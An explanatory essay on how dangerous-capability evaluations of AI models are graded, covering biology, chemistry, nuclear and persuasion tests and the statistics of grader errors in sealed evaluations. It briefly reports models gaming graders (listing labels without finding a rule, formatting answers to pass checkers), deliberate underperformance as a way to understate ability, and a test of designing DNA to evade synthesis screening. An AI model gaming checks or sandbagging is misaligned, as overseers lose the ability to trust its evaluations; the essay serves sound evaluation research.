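Code can verify a successful cyberattack by checking for the stolen secret or crashed program it leaves. Advice on biology or chemistry is only text, because a person still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work. For this reason, SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, doubts in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that dangerous ability in biology will have a single clear threshold. It expects a spectrum of uplift, the extent to which a model helps its users.

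A harmless example shows why troubleshooting advice is hard to grade by matching text. Someone asks why a batch of home-made yoghurt didn't set. The milk may have been too hot when the starter culture went in, the starter too old, or the kitchen too cold. A good adviser may ask a question first, then starts with the most likely cause that is easy to check. Exact matching would reject most good replies, and a search for the word "temperature" would accept a list of 20 possible causes in no useful order.

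Anthropic's risk policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few specialists whose expertise is needed to develop new ones. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the first threshold but not the second. Its reasons include the model's weak original ideas, over-optimistic plans and poor judgement about how errors build up over a long project, none of which can be graded against an answer key.

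### Multiple-choice tests and their successors

Early tests avoided the problem by giving models a set of answers to choose from. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), open models score 78% to 86% on the biology questions and 65% to 77% on the chemistry questions.

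Such scores are weak evidence of practical skill. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, WMDP's purpose was to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. Models can also answer some of its questions from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) showed three models the options without the question, and all three picked the right one for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

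LAB-Bench, published in 2024, moved closer to laboratory work but kept the multiple-choice format. Its ProtocolQA tasks present a published protocol with a step altered or removed, and the model has to work out from the failed result what to fix. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. The median scientist scored 42% and the consensus answers scored 54%. Every model scored below both figures, although AI systems at the time already outperformed experts on most multiple-choice biology tests.

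*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, drops the multiple-choice options. Models' accuracy on its more than 1,900 tasks was 26% to 46% lower than on the original. The change in format explains only part of the gap, because many of the new tasks also require the model to find the right paper or read a DNA sequence from a file.

Questions without multiple-choice options can sometimes still be graded deterministically. One benchmark has 400 questions about DNA and protein sequences, built from 20 templates with 20 variants each. One template asks for a pair of primers to copy a stretch of DNA. Many pairs would work, so the grader simulates the copying reaction and checks the product. Templates suit a confidential test because an evaluator can generate new questions for a grader that both parties have already approved.

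### Choosing every correct option

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, asks 322 questions, some with images, about problems in virology experiments. The model must select every correct statement and no others, so a blind guess is rarely right. Experts score 22.1% on average.

Models now score well above that. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured a score of 52.0%, higher than that of any expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5.

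Anthropic had recently updated its software for running the test, and the update reversed the order of the two models. Under the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Anthropic doesn't consider differences of this size meaningful. But two parties who had agreed on the questions and the answer key without agreeing on the software could have disagreed about which model was stronger.

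SecureBio has built similar tests for general molecular biology, where GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, and for work with high-concern human pathogens, where it scored 64.7%. Refusals complicate the comparison with other models. On the pathogen test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Opus 4 more than 90%, and both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 66% of the rest right. Its score is 43% if refusals count as wrong and 66% if they are excluded. The first figure reflects both willingness and ability, and the second is a fair estimate of ability only if the refused questions were no harder than the others. For the tests where refusals had lowered scores, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual harmlessness safeguards. The parties to a sealed test should agree on which version the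 developer will load, and the enclave should release the number of refusals.

A model can also refuse a task and still submit a correct answer. In one of SecureBio's agent tests, GPT-5.5 often declined to help and then submitted a partly correct solution. A grader that gave zero to any response containing a phrase such as "I can't help" would have understated the model's ability. Graders should score the answer field and count refusals separately.

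### Designs that a simulator can run

Cloning, in molecular biology, means assembling pieces of DNA and copying the result in living cells. Laboratories do this every day, usually with plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) turned 50 requests from real laboratory notebooks into tasks that code can grade.

The agent receives a request and an inventory of starting materials. It writes a protocol in a language with 42 operations, such as cutting, joining and copying DNA, and a simulator runs it. The agent may take any route, but it passes only if the simulation ends with a single isolated product that matches a hidden target sequence.

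GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 27.0% of its attempts. With ten attempts per task, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. Many failed protocols had the right overall plan but used primers that could not work as a pair, or DNA ends that would join to each other.

Because the simulator replaces the laboratory, its assumptions partly determine which answers are marked correct. It may reject primers that would have worked in a real experiment, and it can't model a contaminated sample or a technician's unsteady hand.

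Another 15 tasks come closer to testing judgement. The agent gets a scientific aim and has to decide which DNA constructs the experiment needs. In one task, 38 of 39 submissions contained the same four correct constructs, but none included a fifth, a control that would have ruled out a rival explanation. In another, the agent had to find the smallest set that could settle a question. Most models submitted four and passed, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol built eight every time and failed.

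Requiring a complete or minimal set therefore lets code check one part of experimental judgement, but only where the designer already knows which controls matter. Ten of the 15 tasks also need a model judge to assess the written reasoning. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, though Sivakumar and colleagues also ran Mythos 5.1 as a judge to measure how well the two agreed.

### Predictions scored against measurements

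Some biological questions have numerical answers that an evaluator can keep secret by not publishing the experiment. Anthropic used two such tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company.

In the first, the model receives RNA sequences with a score for each, but not what the score measures. It has to predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. The grader compares the predicted order with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

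ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of sequences and d is the difference between a sequence's predicted rank and its true rank. With four sequences and the last two swapped, Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1, and random orders average 0.

Since 2018, Dyno has given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Its average design score was above the 75th percentile of the human participants. Its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile, and one attempt at prediction beat the best human.

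The second task concerns adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and are used to deliver gene therapy. The model sees 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's protein shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble properly. The grader calculates the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working shell received a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two working shells received 0.9 and 0.6, and two faulty ones received 0.7 and 0.2. The working shell has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with an expected 0.5 for guessing.

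No human has taken this test. Anthropic instead compared Mythos 5.1 with ESM-2, a specialised protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did better using only its own knowledge and reasoning.

Both graders need only a few lines of code and don't have to interpret prose, but they measure only ranking. If the model halved all its probabilities, the AUROC would still be 0.75, even though the estimates would be far too low for the working shells. Poor calibration was among the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold, so it is important to test. The grader could also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 for a working shell and 0 for a faulty one. In this example, halving the probabilities worsens the score from 0.175 to 0.231.

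Scoring new designs is harder than scoring predictions, because nobody has measured a sequence the model has just invented. Inside an enclave, the grader would need a formula or a trained model that can score any sequence. An agent that searched long enough might find sequences that score higher than they should.

The DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test, also from SecureBio, measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work in a living system, so the true number of working designs could be higher or lower than one. Building the DNA to check would be dangerous. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

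The table sorts the main tests by how much human or model judgement their grading needs.

| Test | What the model submits | Grader | Human result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | One letter | Exact match | Not given | 78% to 86%, open models |
| VCT | All the correct options | Set match | 22.1% on average | 58%, Mythos 5.1 |
| Cloning protocols | A protocol | Simulator and target sequence | Not given | 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra |
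| RNA prediction | A score for each sequence | Rank correlation | 57 participants | Above the 90th percentile, Mythos 5.1 |
| Viral shell prediction | 1,000 probabilities | AUROC | None | Above ESM-2, Mythos 5.1 |
| World Class Bio | Free text | Rubric of required and forbidden points | Almost all experts below GPT-5.5 | 53.2%, GPT-5.5 |
| Expert red teaming | Help with a whole scenario | Experts' ratings from 0 to 4 | Not applicable | Median of 2 in biology, Mythos 5.1 |

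### Where experts still decide

Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk, and relies heavily on people. In red teaming, experts develop a scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. A rating of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4, which no expert has yet given, means it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

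In chemistry, two experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, and a third gave it 0. The median is 3, but the mean is 2. With so few raters, the choice between median and mean can change the result by a whole level.

A different exercise paired biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. But the plant-disease specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Code could award a point for that observation only if the designer had already thought of it.

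Trials with people measure more directly how much a model helps. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that people who used that model in a virology planning trial made 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people who used Opus 4.6.

Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 agreed that it probably doesn't cross the second threshold. They objected that this conclusion depended on the subjective ratings of possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. They also suspected that the RNA task understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. They asked for new automated tests of the main obstacles to causing serious harm, or of safe substitutes for them.

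More tests like the existing ones would not help much, because Mythos 5.1 already passes most of Anthropic's benchmarks for notable ability, and a test of a necessary skill is most informative when the model fails it. The verdict depended on failings that those benchmarks don't measure. A useful new test would have to measure those failings, for instance by checking whether a model notices that a harmless plan needs more staff or space than the question allows.

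The expert exercises continued with Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card as reporting that no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that matching the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below the second threshold but wants to know what number would have crossed it. Two parties who distrust each other would have to agree on that number before the test.

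### Three ways to make an open question checkable

The yoghurt question has no fixed answer, but a designer can turn it into questions that do. The table gives three methods.

| Method | Question | What the grader checks | What the question no longer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose all that apply | Which of these six changes could have stopped the yoghurt from setting? | The set of letters | Thinking of the causes, and deciding which to check first |
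| Find the planted error | One step in this recipe will make it fail. Which one? | The step number | Noticing that something is wrong without being told |
| Predict a measurement | How acidic will the milk be after six hours at 43 °C? | A number, within a tolerance | Explaining the result, or knowing what to do about it |

The first method gives the model ideas it might not have had. For example, a model that would not have thought of an old starter culture can still recognise it in a list. The designer must also be certain about every option, because one debatable statement makes the whole set unreliable.

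For planted errors, Laurent and colleagues asked experts to make a change that would cause a clearly negative result, and asked models to name only one important error. Without that limit, models tended to suggest several changes, which would let them cover many possibilities. Code can grade the answer if the model gives a step number, and in a 20-step protocol a blind guess succeeds 5% of the time. A model may remember the published version and spot the difference, so some protocols came from experts' own unpublished work. Including protocols with no error, and accepting "none" as an answer, would partly test whether models can notice that there is a problem. The tasks would still leave out many real failures, because those come from a bad ingredient or poor technique and not from the written instructions.

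A question that asks the model to predict a measurement contains no hints about the answer, and an unpublished result can't be in the model's training data. But someone has to run the experiment, preferably several times to see how much the result varies. The method also covers only outcomes that an instrument can measure, so a model could predict the acidity correctly and still advise the cook badly.

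Combining the methods recovers some of what each one loses. The model could first find the faulty step and then give the temperature that should replace it, earning a point only if both answers are right. As with the rewritten question in WebArena Verified, the designer should compare the new task with the ability it was originally meant to test and state what is missing, since a high score would not show that the model is a good adviser.

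### Multiple choice against free answers

A fourth method keeps the question open-ended and has a model compare the answer with the key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this answer matching. It calls the model a matcher and uses "judge" only for a model that doesn't see the key.

The options in a multiple-choice test can give away the answer. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick answers without seeing the questions. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. A language model had written many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro. A model that sees the question could also use clues in the options, though it won't necessarily do so.

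Chandak and colleagues then compared several ways of grading one model's mathematics, using Math-Verify's verdicts on its free answers as the standard. They measured agreement with Scott's π,

π = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree and e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Method | Agreement with the standard (π) |
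|---|---|
| Free answer, matched to the key by a small model | 0.97 |
| Free answer, judged by a large model without the key | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

If both graders accept about half the answers, a π of 0.97 means they agree on about 98% of verdicts, and a π of 0.26 means they agree on about 63%. Most of the multiple-choice errors came from giving the model points for questions it could not answer without the options.

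The third row matters for tests like VCT, because choosing every correct option also requires judging each one. Judging options separately gave a total of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, yet the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model could answer. Errors in opposite directions had largely cancelled out, so an enclave that released only the total would hide the disagreement.

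The results were similar for questions with answers in words. People graded 800 responses, and small matchers agreed with them almost as closely as two people agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models' scores fell by more than 20% without the options, the best reached 60%, and the rankings changed. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

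These are good reasons to use a matcher in a sealed test, and a model with four billion parameters fits easily in an enclave. But Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could game the matcher, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once. In earlier research on mathematics, a judge often accepted a mere claim to know the answer. Chandak and colleagues also excluded more than half of their questions, which were too vague without their options or had more than one right answer. They would probably have excluded a question about how to advise someone for the same reasons.

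Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score beside the score from the matcher, because a model that does well only with the matcher would be suspect. Two parties could make the code-graded multiple-choice score official and use the matcher as a check. Limiting each free answer to a few words would leave the model less room to hedge or to give the matcher instructions.

### Nuclear tests

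Little information about nuclear tests is public. Anthropic reports in the Mythos Preview system card that outside groups, including government organizations, tested the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company's own weapons tests described there cover only chemistry and biology. In 2025 the company announced a classifier, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Such a classifier protects a model in use but doesn't measure what the model can do.

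Many questions in nuclear physics have numerical answers, so a grader with a tolerance could mark them. Secrecy is the larger problem, because a government can't show classified questions or answers to a company. An enclave could help if the government loaded an encrypted answer key and the company inspected only the grading code. The company would then have to trust an answer key it could never check, and the government might decide that even the score was too sensitive to share.

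### Persuasion changes people, not files

Persuasion changes what people believe or do, and no answer key can contain that change. Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself on simulated people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured effects only on simulated people.

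Measuring the real effect requires an experiment in which the evaluator randomly assigns volunteers to talk with the model about either a harmless policy question or something unrelated, then asks everyone for their opinion on the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has 1,000 people, the formula used earlier for timed programs gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which is too large to detect a 1-point shift. Reducing it to half a point would take 7,200 people in each group. The evaluator could also give each volunteer a small sum of money and record how much they donate, which measures behaviour instead of stated opinion.

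Code can do all the arithmetic for a persuasion test, and both parties can check the code in advance. But the code only counts what people did, so a second run with different volunteers would give a somewhat different score, even with the same model and grader. The volunteers also have to read the model's messages, so the responses can't stay inside the enclave. Simulated volunteers would keep everything inside, but the score would then depend on how another model responds to persuasion.

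## How grading errors distort a score that nobody can inspect

Suppose a developer and an evaluator agree to restrict a model if it scores 50% or more on a test, and it scores 47%. The model's true score may be below 50%, or the grader may have rejected enough correct answers to push it below the threshold. Outside an enclave, the parties could find out by reading the responses, but with a sealed test they have only the total score and what they learned about the grader beforehand.

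### From the true score to the measured score

Let p be the true score, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Let f be the grader's false-negative rate and e its false-positive rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − f of the correct answers, which adds (1 − f)·p to the score. It also accepts a share e of the wrong answers, which adds e·(1 − p). The measured score m is the sum:

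m = (1 − f)·p + e·(1 − p)

If p = 55%, f = 14% and e = 0, then m = 0.86 × 55% = 47.3%. The model's true score is above the 50% threshold, but the enclave reports that it is below. With this grader, a model needs a true score of 50%/0.86 = 58.1% to reach a measured 50%. A false-negative rate of 14% is realistic, since it is the highest of the three average rates Huang and colleagues found for mathematics graders.

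False positives raise the score instead. The net bias is

m − p = e·(1 − p) − f·p

which is zero when p = e/(e + f). Below that point the measured score is too high, and above it the score is too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a model judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its errors cancel only when the true score is 75%.

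The table shows the measured score for three graders.

| True score | f = 14%, e = 0 | f = 0, e = 10% | f = 14%, e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| 30% | 25.8% | 37.0% | 32.8% |
| 55% | 47.3% | 59.5% | 51.8% |
| 90% | 77.4% | 91.0% | 78.4% |

False positives matter most for weak models, which give more wrong answers. The second grader makes a model that can do 5% of the tasks appear to do almost three times as many, and the parties could mistake this for an emerging ability. The third grader puts the 55% model on the correct side of the threshold, but only because its false positives and false negatives partly cancel.

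### Why more questions don't help

A score also varies because the test uses only a sample of the questions it could have asked. For n independent questions, the standard error from sampling is

√(m(1 − m)/n)

With m = 47.3% and n = 200, the sampling error is 3.5 points, less than half the 7.7-point bias. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but leaves the bias unchanged. The next table shows the 55% model as the test grows.

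| Questions | Sampling error | Bias | Chance of scoring below 50%, f = 14% | Chance with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 7.7 points | 76% | 7% |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 7.7 points | 93% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 7.7 points | 99% | Under 0.001% |

A longer test therefore makes the wrong result more certain. An ordinary confidence interval does not show this problem, because it covers only sampling error. Lee and colleagues simulated tests of 1,000 questions with the judge described above. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values of the true score.

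Asking the model each question several times doesn't remove the bias either, and the errors tend to repeat. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, graded eight answers from a small Qwen model to each of 24,998 mathematics questions. The correlation between grading errors on the same question was 0.53, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the grader errs on all eight answers or none. For k answers with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

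k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

Eight answers averaged out grading errors less well than two independent answers would have. The correlation between errors was 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots, but almost zero for answers with units written in words. Part of the correlation may come from the questions rather than the notation. Gupta and Joshi repeat Xin's caution that differences in question difficulty can produce a correlation on their own.

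Repeated attempts are particularly misleading when a test counts the questions a model solves at least once. If the grader rejected each correct answer independently 14% of the time, it would reject eight correct answers to the same question about once in 7 million cases. But a grader that can't parse the notation the question calls for will always reject all eight.

### Which way each kind of grader errs

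In their survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi conclude that answer checkers mostly reject correct answers, while unit tests mostly accept wrong programs. On the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of one model's programs that stronger tests rejected. People who inspected those programs found that only about half were wrong, so the stronger tests made mistakes too.

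Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a grader tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers depends on what it checks and who built it. Tests that a language model wrote to repair weak ones were faulty 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified likewise found many tests that rejected correct patches. An answer checker can wrongly accept answers if it checks only a sign of the right answer. In one logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. Some models learned to list the labels without finding a rule.

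State checkers can also err mainly in one direction. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) grades agents by the effects of their actions on outside software tools. Human reviewers checked all 750 of one model's results and agreed with the grader on 74% of them. They agreed with about 95% of its passes, so most of the disagreement was over runs it had marked as failures.

A test that combines short answers with coding tasks may therefore have errors in both directions. The parties should estimate f and e separately for each type of task, because a single average rate would be wrong for both types.

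### Correcting the score

If the parties know the two error rates, they can solve the equation for the true score:

p = (m − e) / (1 − f − e)

With m = 47.3%, f = 14% and e = 0, this gives 47.3/0.86 = 55%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening tests. It works for any yes-or-no test with known error rates, whether the result comes from code, a model or a chemical reaction.

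*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to an HIV survey. Twelve of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. The rapid test missed 5.9% of infections and gave a positive result for 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the earlier study of the test's accuracy, which included only 32 uninfected people.

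Correcting for a grader's errors changes a score more the further the score is from the point where those errors cancel. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge missed 12.9% of real matches and accepted 3.2% of non-matches, so its errors cancel when the match rate is 3.2/16.1, or about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers matched around 20% of the time, so the correction changed their result by less than one point. It mattered more for pairs that included a human, whose raw match rates were about 5% to 8%.

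Correcting a score also widens its margin of error. In the threshold example, dividing by 0.86 increases the sampling error from 3.5 to 4.1 points. If the evaluator estimated f by having people mark 100 correct answers, the uncertainty in f raises the total to 4.7 points. The corrected score is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 64%. The correction removes the bias but doesn't establish that the model is above 50%, so the contract should specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold. Increasing the test to 2,000 questions would still leave an error of 2.6 points, mostly from estimating f with only 100 marked answers.

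### When the correction fails

The formula can give impossible results. If the measured score is 2% and the parties believe that e = 5%, the corrected score is negative, which suggests that their estimate of e is wrong for this test or that the score is low by chance. If f + e = 100%, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. This can happen when a model's answer format makes the grader reject every answer, which gives a score of zero however many answers are correct.

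A result of zero is hard to interpret even when the fault is less extreme. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that found no defects in a batch of work by transaction agents in which human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula could not recover any of them. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the cases independently.

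More often, the formula gives a believable number based on error rates that don't apply. Lee and colleagues say that the error rates must be the same in the test as in the sample used to measure them, though they may differ between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the parties measure f = 14% on one model and then test another whose notation raises f to 30%. If the second model's true score is 55%, its measured score is 38.5%. Correcting this with the 14% rate gives 44.8%, which is still below the threshold.

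*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a poor grader can distort scores. Two model judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead of Gemma over Qwen | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Lead in the raw scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
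| Lead after correcting both with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |

The correction made a wrong comparison worse because both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers. It divides by 1 − f − e, which was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the rates. Code graders for mathematics usually do far better. When 1 − f − e is 0.86, the division magnifies a mistake by only about a sixth.

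Using separate rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Another method combines the judge's verdicts with human marks on a sample of the tested model's own answers. It identified the better model but put its lead at 13 to 15 points. It would also require someone to read answers that a sealed test is meant to keep secret.

Errors that cluster on hard questions cause a similar problem. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, the hard ones have longer answers, and the grader rejects 2% of correct answers to easy questions and 26% of correct answers to hard ones.

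| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions solved | 90% | 95% |
| Hard questions solved | 10% | 65% |
| True score | 50% | 80% |
| Share of correct answers rejected | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Measured score | 47.8% | 70.6% |

The grader's rules haven't changed, but its false-negative rate has more than doubled because the later model solves more of the hard questions. If the parties correct the later score with the earlier model's rate, they get 74% instead of 80%. Huang and colleagues observed this effect in real graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, in which a model judge without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

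### How people find errors in open benchmarks

A total score doesn't show how far grading errors have shifted it, so somebody has to check actual answers. A measured score of 47.3% is consistent with a true score of 47.3% if the grader is perfect, 55% if it rejects 14% of correct answers, or 41.4% if it accepts 10% of wrong ones. Similarly, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a model learns from a faulty grader, the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, even if rewards are rising while correctness falls.

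With open benchmarks, people can do this. Hugging Face still had the answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models when it re-graded its leaderboard, and an outside researcher noticed the faults in CORE-Bench that had held a score at 78% instead of 95%. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe a more systematic search. They examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs by 13 leading models, in three steps:

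1. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved, and for tasks where stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones.
2. They gave the full transcripts and the answer key to model judges, without the original verdict, and asked whether each run should have passed.
3. They checked the flagged tasks by hand.

Half of the tasks were flawed. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's strictest measure counts a task only if the agent solves it in all five attempts. After Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, the average score on that measure rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They later learned that another team had already found many of the same faults. This kind of overlap is possible only when several groups can see the same transcripts.

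A sealed test removes most of these clues. The first step requires results for each question from several models, but an enclave may test only one model and release one number. The second and third steps require the transcripts. In the design by Trask and colleagues, the enclave sends aggregate results to the evaluator and then shuts down, which protects both parties' secrets but destroys the evidence of any grading error. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting transcripts and giving independent evaluators restricted access to them. Two rivals could adopt this only if they agreed before the test on who would read the transcripts.

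Transcripts also show why a score is low. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that in more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke one of the benchmark's instructions. Some of those answers may have been wrong anyway, but a reader can check this in the transcripts.

### Who gains from each error

When a high score triggers restrictions, false negatives benefit the developer, because a dangerous model can pass as safe. They harm the public and the evaluator, whose test has missed the danger. False positives make a safe model look dangerous, which harms its developer and benefits the developer's competitors, and perhaps an evaluator that wants restrictions for other reasons. Each party therefore has good reason to look for the errors that hurt it and little reason to report the others.

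Developers want high scores on ordinary leaderboards, so they have reason to complain when a grader rejects correct answers. In a dangerous-capability test, reporting the same fault could bring restrictions on the developer's product, and the developer may be the only party that knows how its model writes answers. False negatives may therefore survive much longer than on a public leaderboard.

Known error rates can also affect who takes a test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that an ordinary statistical test lets a fixed share of non-compliant models through, which gives their providers a reason to act strategically. If submitting a model costs 15% of what passing is worth, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of passing is above 15%. In the 200-question example, the 55% model has a 7% chance of passing by staying below the threshold with a perfect grader and a 76%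 chance with the faulty one, so the faulty grader makes submitting worthwhile. Even with a perfect grader, ten attempts on fresh questions would give the model about an even chance of passing at least once. The contract should limit the number of attempts and count all of them.

Gupta and Joshi found that the damage grading errors do to training depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger them than on how often they occur. Their evidence doesn't cover sealed tests, but a developer that has read the grading code also knows which errors are predictable, and so easier to exploit.

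An accidental format failure lowers the score as much as a deliberate one. Suppose a model gets 110 of 200 answers right, but the grader can't read 28 answers, 15 of which are correct. The score is 95 out of 200, or 47.5%, whatever caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues list deliberate underperformance alongside grading faults, refusals and missing tools as reasons a score can understate a model's ability.

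The parties can sometimes avoid arguing about motives by calculating how much the unreadable answers could have changed the score. The true score would be 47.5% if all 28 were wrong and 61.5% if all were right, assuming the grader made no mistakes on the answers it could read. Since this range includes 50%, the result is inconclusive, and a rule based on the range treats honest and dishonest developers alike.

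### When only the trend matters

One reply to all this is that the exact score doesn't matter if the parties only want to know whether models are improving. A grader that always takes off the same amount would still show the trend. The formula supports a version of this argument. If two models have true scores p₁ and p₂ and the same error rates, the measured difference is

m₂ − m₁ = (1 − f − e)(p₂ − p₁)

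As long as f + e is below 100%, the better model gets the higher score on average, but grading errors shrink the gap. With f = 14% and e = 0, an improvement from 35% to 55% appears as one from 30.1% to 47.3%, or 17.2 points instead of 20.

In *DynamicMCPBench*, the reference solutions failed to reproduce the required effects in 104 of the 750 tasks. Dropping those tasks raised every model's score by about six points but left the ranking unchanged, so a reader could still have used the faulty version to find the best model.

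The argument fails if the error rates change between models. In the example with easy and hard questions, a true gain of 30 points appears as 23 because the grader rejects more of the later model's correct answers. The measured score can also rise without any true gain when a new model formats its answers better. If f falls from 14% to 2% while the true score stays at 55%, the measured score rises from 47.3% to 53.9%. The model can then appear to have crossed a danger threshold when it has only learned to follow formatting instructions. Gupta and Joshi cite models that adapted to their graders in this way during training, for instance by boxing an answer so that Math-Verify would accept it.

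Errors elsewhere in an analysis can also distort a trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in fitting the curves that turn successes and failures into time horizons. Fixing it lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had exaggerated the rate of progress.

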